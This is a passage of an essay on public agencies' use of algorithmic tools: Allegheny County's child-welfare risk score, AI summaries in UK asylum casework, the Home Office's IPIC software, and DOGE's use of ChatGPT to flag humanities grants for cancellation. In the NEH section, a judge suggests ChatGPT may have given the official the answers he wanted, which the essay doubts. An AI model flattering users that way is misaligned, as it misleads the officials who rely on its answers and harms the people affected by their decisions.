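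The county also commissioned outside reviews of the tool. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng et al., 2021) reports that two researchers carried out an ethical analysis before the launch and that an independent evaluation followed. That evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), assessed accuracy partly by whether investigations led to further action. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy improved for the children the county investigated and may have fallen slightly for those it did not. Racial differences in investigation rates narrowed, but racial differences in accuracy may have widened. The second version of the tool dropped public assistance records, which partly addresses the objection about poverty, but it still uses criminal and health records.

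The tool also has defenders outside the county. *Big Data Can Save Kids*, an opinion article in City Journal, accuses the Associated Press of misrepresenting the tool and ignoring causes of racial differences other than bias, such as family structure. Even if those causes are real, that does not show that the score measures them correctly.

The tool appears to still be in use. Allegheny County DHS's undated web page *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* describes it in the present tense as assisting call screeners. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, July 2026) includes it among six American cases in a study of how welfare systems drift from supporting people to controlling them. Dedyaev argues that agencies do so because they can easily count savings and violations but not the crises they prevented, and that the best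 indicator of this drift is who bears the burden of a false alarm. In Allegheny County, that burden falls largely on the family, which faces an unnecessary investigation.

### Overrides as a limited budget

Allegheny's supervisors believed that they could override the tool only so often before someone objected. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) build a mathematical model of an official in roughly this position. The official has a fixed number of overrides for a given period, so using one leaves fewer for later cases. Most research instead treats each override as a separate choice.

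The standard rule in the model gives help to the neediest household, while an override gives it to the household that would benefit most. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit an official can expect from *t* remaining cases with *k* overrides left. With *t* cases still to come after the present one, the official should override when:

gain from overriding now ≥ *V*(*t*, *k*) − *V*(*t*, *k* − 1)

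The right-hand side is the value of saving the override. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to decide. The standard rule is already best in half of all cases, and an override would gain 10 points on average in the other half. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth 5 points, so the caseworker should use it on the first case only if it would gain at least 5 points.

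The best timing depends on how the gains vary. If every useful override gains about 10 points, the caseworker should override at the first opportunity. If instead nine in ten useful overrides gain 2 points and the tenth gains 82, the average is still 10, but most opportunities fall below the threshold of 5, so the caseworker should usually wait. Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change the best timing, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of distributions.

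The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because the caseworkers had no scoring tool to override, the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted every departure from it as an override.

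The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Overrides were also common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, and the odds were 30% lower in November and 41% lower in December. When the usual rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send someone to a shelter instead if places had opened up in transitional housing. Each additional household that had left in the previous week lowered those odds by about 5%.

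The timing suggests that how officials use their judgement depends on conditions in the office as well as the facts of the case. Two similar households might be treated differently because one arrived when places were free. But Pokharel and colleagues present the calendar results as descriptive only. Households that wait over a weekend may have more complicated problems by Monday, and staffing and budgets also vary with the calendar.

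The results by type of override further weaken the case for a budget. The Monday and October peaks were statistically clear only for decisions to move people down from transitional housing to a shelter. In the model, downward moves save the budget and upward moves spend it, so early spending should have appeared mainly in the upward moves, where the calendar pattern was weak.

Allegheny's monthly reviews are closer to the budget in the model, because supervisors there had a score to override and thought their overrides were being counted. After overriding several scores, a supervisor might accept one they would have rejected at the start of the month. The county could test this by comparing override rates for similar calls early and late in the month.

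## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Caseworkers who decide asylum claims in the United Kingdom now receive AI-written interview summaries. These contain no recommendation, and no score to disagree with like the one that supervisors in Allegheny County could override. A summary can still steer the decision, because it leaves out some facts from a long interview, and a caseworker in a hurry may never find out what is missing. Unlike the hotline experiment, which changed the wording of advice, a summary changes which facts the caseworker has in mind when judging a case.

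Asylum claimants can rarely document what happened to them, so the outcome often depends on whether the caseworker believes their account. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, interviews claimants and keeps a transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker checks the account for detail and consistency, compares it with information about the country the claimant fled, and grants or refuses protection. Caseworkers have wide discretion because there is no formula for how many small contradictions make a story unbelievable.

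### What the two tools do

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns an interview transcript into a short document. Caseworkers can ask the Asylum Policy Search tool, a chat interface, about conditions in a country, and it finds and summarises the relevant Home Office policy notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports that both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers the search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. The summaries became operational on 27 April, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

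Both tools write new text. With an ordinary search, a caseworker who is directed to page 31 of a transcript reads the claimant's own words, while a summary replaces those words with the model's. The AI search tool is further from the original evidence, because the policy notes it draws on already condense reports about a country. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the search tool's output "summaries of summaries". The paper adds that the Home Office is slow to update the notes, and that relying on them may disadvantage people in unusual circumstances. For example, the tool could give a caseworker an unhelpful answer about someone from a small religious group that the notes barely mention, even if it reproduced the notes perfectly.

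### Two accurate summaries of the same answer

Suppose a woman gives this answer in her asylum interview (the example is invented):

> The men came to my house one evening in March. I know it was March because my daughter had just had her birthday. At the airport I said February, but I had not slept for two days. There were three men, or four, it was dark. They asked for my brother. One had a burned hand, and he was holding a paper with my brother's name on it.

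One summary might read:

> The claimant says that three or four men came to her house one evening in March and asked for her brother. At the airport she said that this happened in February. She is unsure how many men there were.

Another might read:

> The claimant says that men came to her house one evening in March, just after her daughter's birthday, and asked for her brother. One had a burned hand and was holding a paper with her brother's name on it.

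Every statement in both summaries matches the interview, and neither summary mentions credibility. The first includes the contradiction about the month but omits her explanation, the burned hand and the paper. A caseworker reading it may start looking for other inconsistencies. The second omits the contradiction and keeps specific details that can make an account sound like a real memory, so a caseworker may begin by believing her.

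Summarising a claimant's answer requires choosing what matters. Caseworkers also make this choice when they take notes, but they do so differently from one another and have read what they leave out. The summary tool applies one model and one set of instructions to every claimant. If those instructions include looking for inconsistencies, all the summaries will emphasise them. Whoever writes the instructions then has some of the influence that Bovens and Zouridis attributed to the designers of Dutch benefit systems. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office has refused to disclose these instructions. The published evidence does not show whether the summaries lean towards belief or doubt.

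### The 2024 pilots

The main evidence about the tools comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Home Office trialled each tool in two decision-making units, where some caseworkers worked without it for comparison.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
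| Caseworkers with the tool / without it | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The AI summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes when reviewing a transcript, or 32% of the time taken without a summary, so a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while the caseworker was writing the decision.

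Technical specialists read every interview summary before any caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. Only 26 users who received the remaining summaries answered the survey, and 23% of them (about six caseworkers) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Most respondents (77%) said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Users of the search tool said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their questions. However, only 54% of those surveyed said they would continue using it, compared with 65% for the summary tool.

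The interview summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. The missing references also make errors harder to catch. A caseworker who doubts that the woman in the example said "February" must search a long transcript for the passage. With a page number, they could check in a minute. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the summary contains no sentence for the caseworker to doubt.

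### Whether the summaries influenced decisions

The Home Office concluded that the summary tool did not affect the quality of decisions and that users felt it did not influence them. Its evidence included 11 interviews with caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced or could influence a decision, since the tool does not replace any stage of the process. But the tool could influence decisions without replacing a stage, for example if caseworkers spend a third less time on that stage. Caseworkers would also struggle to notice this kind of influence, because someone who has absorbed a summary's emphasis will probably feel that the conclusion is their own.

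The second piece of evidence was a small sample of decisions that the department checked with its usual quality assurance system, Calibre. Checkers upheld a similar proportion from both groups, and none of their reasons for rejecting a decision related to the tool. The evaluation does not state how many decisions they checked. Calibre is also too imprecise for this purpose. The borders inspectorate later calculated that 54% of decisions across the main adult units in one year were satisfactory. The Home Office calculated 62%, and the two could not reconcile their figures.

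Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups either, but the pilot could have detected only a large difference. Even with all 429 logged cases, and with about half the claims succeeding, the grant rates would have had to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing averages would also miss the effect of the summaries if they helped some claimants and harmed an equal number of others.

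The department chose the units because they were available, and says they may not be representative. The evaluation does not describe any random assignment of caseworkers or cases, so differences between the groups may have hidden an effect. Most importantly, specialists had checked the pilot's summaries in advance and removed the worst 9%, whereas caseworkers now receive almost all summaries unchecked.

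The time saving is a reason to suspect some influence. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, because people can read a document faster when they already know its outline, and some caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory of a case. The pilot did not record whether caseworkers skipped passages or found their way around the transcript more quickly.

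A better test would be to give many caseworkers the same transcript, each with one of several accurate summaries chosen at random, and compare their credibility findings. Similar findings across the summaries would be much stronger evidence for the Home Office's conclusion than caseworkers' own impressions.

### Checks since the rollout

Open Rights Group spent six months seeking information through freedom of information requests and questions that two members of Parliament put to ministers. It found that Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, which it puts at 0.3% of the total. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the full findings by the immigration law information service EIN, reports that 22% of the 203 failed a first assessment. Specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30. Illingworth,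 citing the department's replies, reports 139 passes and 45 failures at the first stage. The 45 failures match the 22%, but the two counts leave 19 of the 203 summaries unexplained.

Counting only the second-stage failures gives 30 out of 203, or 15%. Open Rights Group compares both percentages with the 9% in the pilot and concludes that errors have become more common. They may have, but the standards differed. In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries with inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, a summary failed if specialists judged it useless for getting oriented in the case or gave it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency.

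The 0.3% is also an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The estimate assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, based on the department's average monthly caseload. But the tool became operational only on 27 April, so about three months of cases, or around 52,500, is more realistic. That would raise the share checked to 0.4%.

That correction hardly matters for estimating the failure rate, which depends on how many summaries the specialists checked and how they chose them. If they chose the 203 at random, the first-stage failure rate across all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. But checking so few does little to protect claimants. If caseworkers received 50,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, about 7,500 were unfit, and the specialists found 30. Caseworkers can also report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports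 in four months.

The marking form is less strict about omissions than about false statements. According to Illingworth, specialists score summaries on five criteria. One is relevance, which measures whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary by itself. Both invented summaries of the woman's answer could therefore pass, since neither contains a factual error and both would help a caseworker get oriented. A summary with very large gaps might still fail as useless, but one that omitted a single decisive fact could easily pass. A newer language model might make fewer factual errors, but it would still have to select which facts to leave out.

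The search tool gets even less checking. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, EIN reports. The department logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, according to a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Auditors could ask the logged questions again and compare the answers with the policy notes, but the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of either tool.

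The promised gain in speed has not appeared in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and priorities could also have changed, so these figures do not show that the tools caused the slowdown. But they are a reason to be cautious about estimating the total time saved by multiplying 23 minutes by the number of claims.

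### What claimants are told, and the legal opinion

The claimant is the person best able to spot a mistake in a summary, but claimants can correct only the interview record and never see the summary. Turley wrote in August that asylum seekers are "not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims. In an earlier answer, a minister said that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

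In March 2026, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* argued that this silence is probably unlawful. The group had commissioned the opinion from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that officials are using AI and how, and to see what it produced, because a wrong decision can have such grave consequences. They think this applies most strongly to interview summaries, which contain sensitive information that the claimant supplied and can correct.

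The barristers' other main argument is that relying on summaries may make the decision itself legally flawed. English public law requires an official to consider all the relevant evidence. A caseworker who relies on a summary that omits something important may unknowingly fail to do this. If the summary contains a mistake, the decision may rest on an error of fact. They also argue that the Home Office had a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination before using them on real claims.

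The opinion is advice that a campaign group paid for, and a court might disagree with it. Its argument about relevant evidence also depends on how caseworkers behave, because a caseworker who reads the whole transcript carefully has considered the evidence, however poor the summary was. The argument about telling claimants is stronger in this respect, because it does not require proof that a summary changed anyone's mind.

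In reply, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson added that the department monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Norris had told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. The caseworker's role matters legally because UK data protection law has stricter safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

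If caseworkers follow that rule, an omission from the summary should do limited harm. But Alsherif and Deen point out that the rule does not require them to compare the summary with the transcript. A caseworker who had read the first invented summary might read the whole interview with the confusion about February in mind and give less weight to the burned hand. Alsherif and Deen also object that having a person sign the decision does not address how the tool shaped what that person read.

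Outsiders have had difficulty testing the Home Office's assurances. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on refused information requests, decided that the department could withhold further information about the pilot evaluation. The ICO accepted that exemptions for policy-making and confidential information applied (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tools are also missing from the government's public register of algorithms, although the department says it is completing the records retrospectively.

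### The pressure on caseworkers

Whether caseworkers read every page depends partly on how much time they have. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (Tuckett, 2026), described a service that had put speed ahead of quality for years. In a survey of caseworkers, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, 2% said quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Over about a year, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after 11 months in the job.

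This turnover may make the summaries more influential, since newer workers in Allegheny County followed their tool's scores more closely. If British caseworkers keep leaving after a year, most of the workforce will soon never have decided a claim without a summary.

The inspection also suggests that many decisions were unsound before the national rollout of summaries. Inspectors counted 54% of decisions from the year to October 2025, before the rollout, as satisfactory. The National Audit Office found significant or more serious errors in 42% of sampled decisions from the year to May 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. Inspectors who read case files found that caseworkers had not explored important facts adequately and had recorded them poorly. An exhausted caseworker can miss the burned hand too, so a good summary might improve some decisions. Nobody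 has published a comparison of what the tool omits with what caseworkers overlook on their own.

Inspectors said little about the approved tools because they gathered their evidence before most caseworkers had the summaries. They found that the search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. Of the 138 survey respondents who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed.

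They also found that staff had used Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both approved tools, which would stop unchecked summaries from reaching caseworkers. But some staff under the same targets might turn to unapproved tools instead, and the department would be even less able to check their output.

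Open Rights Group also wants the inspectorate to investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 the inspectorate asked the group for more information while planning its topics for the following year. The inspectorate told WIRED that it was aware of concerns about the tools but could not confirm which topics it was considering until it published its plans.

### IPIC and the effort of rejecting a recommendation

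Staff can rely on an interview summary without effort, but to check it they have to search the transcript. The Home Office built a similar imbalance in effort more explicitly into IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), software that recommends actions to immigration staff. The department told the ICO that the tool's "business rules" include or exclude cases under set conditions and recommend the next action to consider, and that this saves staff from searching records for the next suitable case.

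Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* gives the fullest account of how officials respond to these recommendations. The campaign group obtained internal documents after a year of information requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office. Training materials mention recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay after Brexit. The documents confirm that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, so a mistaken acceptance becomes final sooner.

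A simple calculation shows how the extra work favours acceptance. Suppose an official considers it worth *B* minutes of work to avoid a wrong decision, and an explanation takes *E* minutes. Let *p* be the probability, in the official's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Accepting it has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, plus the *E* minutes of writing. The official should therefore reject it only when:

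*p* > ½ + *E* ÷ (2 × *B*)

If no explanation is required, the official rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If *B* is 20 and explaining a rejection takes 5 minutes, the official rejects only when *p* exceeds 62.5%, so an official who is 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong will still accept it. If tight targets make each minute of writing feel twice as burdensome, the threshold rises to 75%. Requiring an equally long explanation for acceptances would return it to 50%, because both decisions would then take the same amount of writing.

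The calculation assumes that the official has already examined the case. But having to justify changes can also discourage officials from looking for problems, since finding one creates more work. Polish caseworkers, who also had to justify changes, made very few, though they faced other pressures too.

Agencies have good reasons to ask officials to justify departing from a recommendation. The explanations can reveal faults in the software and discourage favouritism. If the recommendations are usually better than officials' own choices, making rejection harder could even improve decisions, as it might have for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. That argument requires evidence that the recommendations are good, but Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which immigration records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A rule applied to a wrong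 record can produce a wrong recommendation.

Privacy International does not report how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations, so the size of the effect is unknown. Accepting a recommendation may sometimes mean only opening a file and considering an action, which is less serious than ordering it. The Home Office has refused to list the decisions the tool covers, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still includes IPIC among the AI tools the department is trying out or using. The department could reduce the imbalance without doubling the paperwork by also asking officials to explain a random sample of their acceptances.

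## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

In March 2025, a US official looking for research grants to cancel had ChatGPT write the explanations for him, whereas British immigration officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation from the IPIC software. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. At the start of April, scholars, museums and other grant holders received notices ending more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. This was the most the agency had cancelled at once since Congress created it in 1965.

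The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and seven individual grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* relies on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that show in unusual detail what an official asked an AI system and what he did with the answers.

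### The normal route of a grant

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's Chair, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. An application goes first to a peer-review panel and then to agency staff, who make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, whose 26 private members are chosen for their knowledge of the field, then reviews the application and advises the Chair. The Chair may not decide before receiving that advice, with narrow exceptions such as some grants of $30,000 or less.

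The Council's recommendations are not binding, but Adam Wolfson, an NEH official who has twice been acting Chair, testified that Chairs had accepted them more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review. He could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in roughly two decades at the agency, and in the examples he remembered, the recipient had broken the terms of the award.

### Two reviews of grants already awarded

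In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice, or what one order called gender ideology. NEH staff reviewed the awards made since President Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable).

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump had set up in January, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no previous experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent the acting Chair, Michael McDonald,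 a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still to pay. Cavanaugh wrote that the government could presumably claw back this money.

The two men received the staff ratings a day later. They read the short project descriptions in the staff's spreadsheet but none of the applications or the agency's assessments of them. Fox then went back to the grants that staff had rated N/A and used ChatGPT to look for more to terminate.

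A second review of only the grants that staff rated N/A could add grants to the list but not remove any. If staff rated 500 grants N/A and a second reviewer wrongly objected to one in five, the list would grow by 100 grants. If staff had also wrongly rated 100 other grants "high", those would stay on the list because nobody would review them again.

### How the question favoured a yes

Fox gave ChatGPT each description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt, which was the same each time, required ChatGPT to answer "factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a short explanation. Four features of this prompt made a "Yes" more likely or a mistaken "Yes" harder to notice.

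- **The words "at all".** They set the lowest possible threshold. Suppose that, of 100 grants, 10 mainly promote DEI and another 30 mention a minority or women's history in passing. A question about the main purpose should produce 10 yeses, while a question about any relation should produce at least 40. The law that created the NEH asks it to support work on the "diversity and richness" of American culture, so many of its grants were bound to have some link.
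- **The undefined term.** Fox did not tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and he admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term. It could mean hiring policies, a political outlook or any subject that involves a minority. ChatGPT was free to use whichever sense fitted the description, and a different one for the next grant.
- **The yes or no answer.** The staff's scale could separate a weak connection from a strong one. ChatGPT had no way to answer "slightly" or "unclear", so a passing mention and a central theme both came out as yes.
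- **The length and order of the answer.** A limit of 120 characters leaves room for one reason and hardly any for a reason against it. Because the verdict had to come first, the explanation could easily become a defence of it. A language model writes each word in the light of those before it, so an explanation that follows "Yes" will tend to support yes. Some versions of ChatGPT reason before they answer, which would weaken this effect, and McMahon does not identify the version Fox used.

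One description was of a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, because the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and ended its answer with "#DEI". The full answer is 178 characters long, well over the limit, but it still doesn't connect the history to diversity, equity or inclusion. The length limit therefore cannot fully explain the poor reasoning.

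ChatGPT's answers on two projects about veterans show the effect of leaving the term undefined. It answered yes for a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans because the series aimed to "uplift and recognize the contributions and experiences of Chinese American veterans". It answered no for a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans". The obvious difference was that the first project named an ethnic group.

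McMahon suggests another cause. ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and gave him those reasons. This is possible only if ChatGPT saw many of the requests together, which the opinion does not establish. If ChatGPT had only been giving Fox the answers he wanted, it also would probably not have said no to the West Texas project. A direct test would give the same model the same descriptions with a different question, such as whether the project's main purpose is to promote DEI, and count how many answers change. McMahon reports no such test, so the effect of each feature of the prompt has to be inferred.

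Fox framed the advice himself by choosing the question, whereas researchers framed it in the hotline experiment. This is hard for anyone else to detect, because a reader who sees "Yes" in a spreadsheet column cannot tell whether the question was about a project's purpose or about any connection at all. The framing in the British asylum summaries is different because it comes from leaving facts out.

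### From the answers to the termination letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into his spreadsheets and merged them with the staff's ratings. The resulting lists had a yes or no column and another headed "DEI Rationale". Fox sent them to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. McDonald later testified that he did not think AI was a suitable tool for choosing grants to terminate.

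McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were weak. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale made clear a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding", but conceded that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before McDonald's email, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not applied such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

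DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them between 1 and 3 April from an address outside the agency. One version told every recipient that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It also alleged that the recipient had materially failed to comply with the grant's terms, although nobody had checked. It gave no reason specific to the grant, so a historian of plastics would not have learned from it that ChatGPT had linked the project to DEI.

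The rationales therefore worked as justification inside the government. They gave each cancellation a reason that looked specific to the grant, and they took almost no effort to produce. Reading the applications would have taken two people working full time more than 14 weeks, at an hour for each of the 1,162 rows of descriptions in Fox's spreadsheet. Only about three weeks passed between the first meeting and the notices.

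Outsiders learned about ChatGPT's role through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI or showed how the grants had been selected. After McMahon ordered the government to search again, it produced about 3,700 more. Before those documents appeared, she had found the claim that DOGE lacked authority unlikely to succeed, but the grant holders later won partly on that claim.

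### Responsibility for ChatGPT's answers

The government argued that if the grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the government's argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test each grant had to pass. She wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented case citations in a brief.

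She also relied on how Fox used ChatGPT's answers. Neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. In his testimony, he defended several of the classifications. For instance, he agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

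McMahon held that when the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". This rules out what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, at least for an official who adopts the output. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an official who reads an AI classification, investigates the case and independently reaches the same conclusion, since nothing like that happened here.

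### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint. DOGE cancelled grants because it thought they expressed views associated with DEI. It also cancelled grants because of their perceived association with the Biden administration, which McMahon treated as a separate violation of the same amendment.
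- **Equal protection.** The Fifth Amendment restricts federal use of classifications such as race and sex. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's rationales singled out grants by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, and the government could not justify doing so.
- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave DOGE no power over NEH grants. Its officials nevertheless chose which ones to end, so they acted beyond any legal authority they had.

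None of these grounds makes it unlawful for an agency to use AI. McMahon objected to the criteria and to who applied them, and her reasoning would still apply to the cancellations if Fox had used only his keyword list. She wrote that nothing in the NEH's statute permitted DOGE's process, but she was referring to the whole process, including the failure to make findings about individual recipients.

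The grant holders had also claimed that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general standards for agency decisions. Of their claims, this one most directly concerned how much individual judgement officials must give each case. McMahon did not decide it, because the other grounds already gave the grant holders the relief they wanted and recent Supreme Court orders had raised doubts about whether her court could hear the claim.

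The judgment permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations or repeating them on similar grounds, and requires it to withdraw the notices. It does not order immediate payment. The NEH can still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant.

### The government's defence and the prospect of an appeal

The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon found that the documents contradicted his testimony so plainly that no trial was necessary. They included his own email, the rejection of his recommendation, and messages in which two other NEH officials told grant holders that DOGE had cancelled their awards. McDonald also could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep.

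The government argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech, and that a newly elected administration may set its own priorities, reward merit and cut waste. McMahon agreed that an administration may do this for future grants, within the limits Congress has set. But McMahon replied that these grants had already been awarded, that Congress had expressly asked the agency to support work on minority cultures, and that DOGE had not assessed merit. The reply is especially strong on merit, because the two officials had not opened any applications and so could not have judged their quality.

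The government's most promising argument may be that a cancelled grant is a broken contract, and that claims for money under federal contracts belong in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court sided with the government in related grant disputes. McMahon ruled that those orders did not govern her case because they concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas the claims she upheld rest on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear those claims or order the government to withdraw a notice.

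It is unclear whether the government has appealed McMahon's ruling, but other cases are testing similar arguments. In October 2026 the government told a federal appeals court in Boston that only the Court of Federal Claims could decide a dispute over nearly $2.7 billion in research grants to Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports this argument and describes the three judges as sceptical. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges on another appeals court instead doubted the challenge to the cuts, questioning whether cutting an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. Neither case involves the NEH or settles how an appeals court would treat McMahon's ruling.

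### How much ChatGPT decided

The American Council of Learned Societies, the lead plaintiff, wrote after the ruling that DOGE employees had "used ChatGPT to override the scholarly review process" (ACLS's *May 13, 2026 Advocacy Update* (2026)). This fairly describes what the employees did, but it could suggest that ChatGPT's answers determined which grants survived, which seems unlikely given the numbers.

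DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, of which 1,057 had a DEI mark and roughly 420 did not. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. About 91% of the roughly 460 grants without a mark therefore lost their funding (or about 90%, if the 40 survivors were at first on the cancellation lists too). Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant with a mark could stay on the list of grants to keep, so a mark raised the chance of cancellation from about nine in ten to certainty.

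This gives a rough upper limit on ChatGPT's influence. If the 1,057 marked grants had survived at the same rate as the unmarked ones, about 9%, just over 90 would have been kept. ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for fewer grants than that, because staff ratings account for some of the marks and few of the marked grants resembled the survivors, which were largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. The officials had largely settled the outcome before ChatGPT answered anything. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible, and Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were looking for any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

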